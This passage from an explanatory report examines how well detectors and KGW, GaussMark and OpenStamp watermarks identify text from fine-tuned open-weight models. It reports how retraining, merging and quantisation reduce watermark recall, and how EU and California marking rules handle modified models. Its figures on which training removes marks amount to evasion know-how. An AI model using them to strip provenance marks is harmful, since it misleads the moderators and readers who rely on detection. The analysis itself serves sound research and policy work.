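Liu and colleagues also found that most older likelihood-based detectors improved when they used an instruction-tuned scoring model instead of its base version, which fits the assistant-style explanation. With Llama 3.2 1B, plain log-probability rose from 66 to 77 on the benchmark's combined score.

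### Getting samples, and the cost to human writers

All these methods work better when they have sample text from the model they are meant to catch, but the number of samples needed varies widely. The probes needed perhaps 50 machine texts, though on generators that were easy to detect. The method in *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations* (2024) also uses a small sample of each model's documents, and it works best when it pools several short texts. To detect tweets from fine-tuned models, Dawkins and colleagues used thousands of tweets per model but reached only 72% to 86% accuracy.

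Finding 50 texts is hard because someone has to know that a machine wrote them. Text left in posts by mistake can reveal this. Once a few such slips had exposed the political network on X, its 130,000 replies could have served as training examples. A court or a company's own rules might also open the records of a fine-tuning service. Neither is likely for the gardener's model, and a moderator who collects suspicious posts instead will include some written by people, which teaches the detector to flag people who write like that.

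The alternative is to train substitute models, as PhantomHunter does. The forum's owner could fine-tune several open models on the forum's old posts for a few dollars. This requires no sample from the gardener, only a rough guess at the training data, which isn't hard to make for a gardening forum.

Retraining a detector can also harm human writers, because it may flag more of their work as AI-generated. A detector's recall can exceed its false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the human and AI text. For tweets from a fine-tuned GPT-4o, TV is at least 0.43. If the true value is close to that, a detector that catches 80% of these tweets will also flag at least about 37% of human ones.

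Running a separate detector for every family also adds false alarms. Twenty detectors that each flag 1% of human texts would together flag about 18% if their mistakes were independent. A single combined score, as in PhantomHunter, avoids this build-up, but its threshold still has to suit the writers being checked, as the flagged human abstracts show.

The builder can control false positives without any text from the hidden model. For the gardening forum, posts from before ChatGPT will do. If a retrained detector flags none of 300 such posts that it hasn't trained on, its false-positive rate on similar writing is below 1% with 95% confidence. Keeping the rate that low usually lowers recall, and measuring recall does require samples from the hidden model. If the builder had 50 of the gardener's posts and the detector caught 40, its true recall could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%.

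## Watermarks in open weights and the rules that rely on detection

Ordinary detectors rely on unintended differences between human and machine writing. A watermark is a difference that a model's maker adds deliberately, usually a slight preference for certain words that readers don't notice but someone with a secret key can measure. Because it doesn't depend on assistant style, it could in principle survive the retraining that defeats GPTZero. The EU and California now require AI companies to mark some of their output, so it matters whether the marks survive retraining.

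### Counting the favoured words

*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a common scheme called KGW, after its inventors' initials. Before the model picks each token, a program uses the previous token and a secret key to select a "green list", a random-looking share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary. It then adds a constant $\delta$ to the model's raw scores for the green tokens, which multiplies their odds by $e^\delta$.

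With $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\delta = 2$, the boost raises the green tokens' combined probability from 25% to 71%. If the model is 99% sure of a token that isn't green, their combined probability rises only from 1% to 7%. Predictable text, such as a worked sum, therefore carries a weaker watermark.

Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. For a text of $T$ tokens, $g$ of them green, the test statistic is

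$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

Suppose a 200-token post has 80 green tokens. Unmarked text would have 50 on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 6.1, so $z$ is 4.9. Fewer than one unmarked text in 100,000 would score that high. A 25-token tweet with the same proportion of green tokens, 10, scores 1.7. It would be classed as unmarked at a threshold of 2.33, which gives a false-positive rate of about 1%.

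Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, point out that the expected count is the same whoever wrote the unmarked text. The test should therefore wrongly flag non-native speakers no more often than journalists, which ordinary detectors can't promise. (Repetitive text is an exception, because each repeated phrase counts the same green tokens again.)

### From the sampling program into the weights

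KGW applies the boost outside the model, in the program that picks each token. A company that runs a model on its own servers can apply the boost to every answer, including answers from a version that a customer has fine-tuned. Google already makes large-scale use of SynthID, which also watermarks text as it is generated.

The gardener runs a downloaded model on their computer with an ordinary program that samples from the model's own probabilities, without the watermark's boost. Many such programs don't include a watermark, so the gardener may have avoided it unintentionally.

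Gu and colleagues therefore trained the preference into the weights. They applied KGW to one copy of Llama 2 7B and trained a second copy to reproduce the first's next-token probabilities, over 5,000 steps of 64 passages each. The second copy then favoured green tokens under ordinary sampling. Half of its 200-token texts had a p-value (the chance that unmarked text would score as high) of about 7 in a billion or less. This mark was weaker than the one KGW leaves when applied during generation, but the detector still separated the model's text from human text with an AUROC of 1.00. A subtler mark, in which the green list depended on the previous two tokens, was harder to learn and gave an AUROC of 0.80.

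Then they trained the watermarked model further on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and the watermark disappeared. They suggested that such watermarks could still suit chat models because they thought users were unlikely to fine-tune them. Many people now retrain assistants, which weakens that suggestion.

It makes sense that training on human text gradually removes a watermark. People don't know the key, so about 25% of the tokens they write are green. Training on their text moves the model's probabilities towards theirs, so its share of green tokens falls back towards 25%.

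A watermark weakened by retraining may still be detectable in longer texts. If retraining cuts the number of green tokens in our 200-token post from 80 to 60, $z$ falls to 1.6 and the test misses the watermark. With the same 30% share of green tokens, a text of about 400 tokens would reach a $z$ of 2.33 on average, as would 16 tweets from one account tested together.

### Detection rates after further training

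*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) made the first systematic comparison. Besides the trained-in KGW mark, it tested *GaussMark* (2025). To add a GaussMark, the maker adds small random numbers to some of the model's weights and keeps those numbers as the key. The detector calculates how each of those weights should change to make a text more probable, then checks whether the changes line up with the key. For unmarked text, the result follows a standard bell curve, so the false-positive rate is again known in advance.

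The table gives recall on text from Llama 2 7B at a false-positive rate of 5%, after LoRA or full fine-tuning.

| Further training | Trained-in KGW | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Web pages, 500 steps, LoRA | 76% | 86% |
| Web pages, 500 steps, full | 35% | 48% |
| Web pages, 2,500 steps, full | 22% | 29% |
| Maths problems, 2,500 steps, LoRA | 99% | 96% |
| Maths problems, 2,500 steps, full | 55% | 66% |

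Each figure comes from only 100 texts, so the 22% could be anywhere from about 15% to 31%. All the test texts were continuations of news articles, which overstates how well the watermarks survive maths training, because they weakened considerably more on maths text.

Compression had little effect on detection, as the argument from total variation distance would suggest. Recall was still at least 95% for both watermarks with weights stored in 4 bits. Merging the watermarked model in equal parts with the unwatermarked original reduced recall to 50% for KGW and 68% for GaussMark.

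Those tests used a base model. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, trained a KGW mark into an assistant, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and then fine-tuned it in ways a real user might. The German training used roughly 58,000 instructions, twice over, and the maths training made one pass through a collection of worked problems. This is recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, by the kind of text the model was writing:

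| Version | English | German | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked assistant | 98.7% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| After German training | 35.4% | 14.0% | 25.0% |
| After maths training | 34.9% | 41.4% | 21.4% |

The watermark faded in all kinds of text, but most in the kind the user had trained on. The gardener trained on forum posts, so a gardening forum would probably have particular trouble detecting the watermark. A job application written with the same model might keep more of it.

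Scharff and colleagues mainly tried to protect marks against merging. At each step of adding the mark, they blended the model with its unmarked original and trained the blend to show the mark. This worked well for merges. When they combined the German and maths versions in equal parts by one common method, recall on German text was 70%, compared with 22% for an ordinary trained-in mark. Their approach did almost nothing against fine-tuning alone. After German training, recall on English text was 34%, compared with 35% for the ordinary mark.

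### Newer marks

OpenStamp, the scheme Bakshi and colleagues devised, changes only the model's last layer. It stores several green lists there, and the model's internal state determines how much each one counts, so that passages with similar meanings favour similar words. The detector averages, over the tokens of a text,

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{marked}}(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{p_{\text{unmarked}}(x_i \mid x_{<i})}.$$

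IRM uses the same kind of ratio to measure assistant training, but here the two models differ only by a secret mark. The ratio uses more of the available evidence than a count of green tokens. Unlike the count, it has no known false-positive rate, because the typical score of unmarked text varies with its source.

Bakshi and colleagues trained watermarked versions of Llama 2 7B to follow instructions, using the public Alpaca dataset, and then measured recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. On news text, recall was still 100% for OpenStamp, 95% for trained-in KGW and 78% for GaussMark. Recall was again lower on the kind of text the training targeted, in this case answers to instructions, at 70%, 9% and 30% respectively.

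OpenStamp also held up better than the other two when Bakshi and colleagues trained the model on web pages with LoRA for up to 2,500 steps, although it weakened steadily. The results look much worse in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026), which tested two OpenStamp models after 500 steps of LoRA training on web pages, about two million tokens. Recall fell from 94.8% to 28.8% for Llama 2 7B and from 85.4% to 11.6% for Mistral 7B. Storing the weights in 8 bits left recall almost unchanged.

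Some of the disagreement is probably due to differences between the tests. Shekhar and colleagues used texts of 64 tokens instead of 200, and they set the detection threshold with a formula that guarantees at most 1% false positives on text from the unmarked model. That threshold flagged none of 500 such texts, so it may have been stricter than necessary.

The scores still separated the two sources well, with an AUROC of 0.975 for Llama and 0.930 for Mistral. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold set at exactly 1% false positives would catch about 67% of the retrained Llama's texts and 41% of Mistral's. This is more hopeful than the headline figures, since a forum could use its members' old posts to set a better threshold. However, the 500 unmarked texts came from language models, and human posts might score differently.

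Shekhar and colleagues also derived a mathematical upper limit on how often the detector can miss a modified model's text. The limit was 100% for all eight versions they tested, including the unmodified ones, so although it is valid, it does not yet guarantee that the detector will catch any of the text.

Another approach is to start with a stronger mark. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) trained models to produce text with higher GaussMark scores while keeping the prose good, which raised recall on Llama 2 7B's news text from 71% to 98%. Under LoRA training on web pages, the stronger mark faded about as fast as the others, but it started higher and was still substantial after 1,500 steps. Gloaguen and colleagues found something similar when they trained a mark into GPT-2 with about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. The extra training raised recall after 2,500 steps of retraining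 on maths problems from 48% to between 81% and 91%, and on web pages from 47% to about 60%. Training a mark into a large modern model this way would be expensive.

None of these researchers fine-tuned a watermarked model on forum posts or novels. Web pages were the closest data they tried, and no watermark kept its original recall after fine-tuning on them.

### A working detector as a condition of release

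*Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms as a condition for public release* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023) proposes requiring developers to demonstrate a reliable way of detecting a model's output, and to provide a public detection tool, before they release the model for public use. The proposal covers text as well as images. The EU and California have both adopted similar rules.

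The developer would have to comply only once, with the original model. Meta could pass by showing that a detector catches Llama's text, but the detector would still miss text from the gardener's version. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring the detector to work after typical modifications too, and the tests that Gloaguen and colleagues assembled would be a reasonable start. But no existing watermark would meet a rule requiring high recall after fine-tuning on web pages, so such a rule would currently amount to a ban on releasing open-weight models.

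### The EU's marking duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers text. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, lists text alongside audio, images and video among the output that providers of generative systems must mark in a machine-readable form. The Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the duties apply. On that timetable, they have been in force for four months. The code, which independent experts drew up, is voluntary and gives companies one way to show that they comply.

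The Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 50, so releasing a model's weights doesn't exempt its maker from the marking requirement. However, the Act requires marks to be robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible. The maker of an open-weight model could argue that it isn't yet feasible to make a mark that survives fine-tuning, and the experiments would support that argument.

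Article 50 does not specify who is responsible after a user retrains a model. The duty to mark output falls on the provider, which the Act defines as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A company that fine-tunes Qwen and sells the result as its own writing assistant seems to fit that definition, and would then be responsible for marking the output. It is much less clear whether a hobbyist with a private copy counts as a provider.

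Article 50 also requires people and organisations that use AI professionally to disclose AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This duty applies whichever model they used, including a retrained one, but retraining makes a breach harder to notice.

### California's rules for licensees and hosts

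California's AI Transparency Act is more explicit about modified models, but its marking duty doesn't cover text. The act took effect on 2 August 2026 and requires a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, as the National Law Review explains. As amended by the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), it applies to companies whose systems have more than a million monthly users. These companies must also offer a free detection tool.

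Under the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, such a company must require licensees by contract to keep the system able to add the disclosure. If the company learns that a licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer do this, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. A legislative analysis for the California State Assembly gives the civil penalty for companies as $5,000.

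From 1 January 2027, websites that share models also may not knowingly offer a generative system that doesn't add the required disclosures, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). This includes sites that let Californians download weights, so it presumably applies to Hugging Face. A model that writes only text has no disclosure to add, so most Qwen derivatives should be unaffected.

Extending these rules to text would be awkward. Meta would have to act within 96 hours of learning that the gardener's training had removed a mark, but it has no way of learning that. What would count as removal is also unclear. After 500 steps of LoRA training, the detector still caught 29% of the texts from one OpenStamp model, so that model could still add a mark, but not reliably. And someone who had only trained a model to improve its German could lose their licence over a side effect they didn't know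 about.

### The case for marking, and how far modification defeats it

The best argument for these duties is that many people use assistants through a company's own service, where the company controls every token. It can watermark text during generation with little overhead and a known false-positive rate. This would also cover the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o that Pangram and GPTZero missed, because OpenAI runs those models for its customers. For open weights, a mark trained into the model should survive in the many copies that users only compress. Only the maker can add a mark before release, while outside detector builders must work with whatever differences remain.

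Critics reply that people with something to hide will use a model that isn't watermarked. For open weights, the experiments largely support this objection, since a modest amount of ordinary training can remove most of a watermark's usefulness, and the CopyCop network already ran its own server. But the objection is weak against watermarking text from hosted services, where a customer's fine-tuning can't disable the watermark.

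A more serious worry is that if most AI text carried a mark, a teacher or moderator might take a missing mark as evidence that a person wrote the text. That conclusion would be wrong for the gardener's posts. A mark isn't firm proof of which model wrote a text either. Gu and colleagues showed that one model can learn another's mark from samples of the other model's text.

Even a watermark that survived any amount of fine-tuning wouldn't cover the open-weight models that companies have already released without one. People have copies of those models and can keep retraining them. OpenStamp can't be added to them because it depends on keeping the unmarked weights secret.
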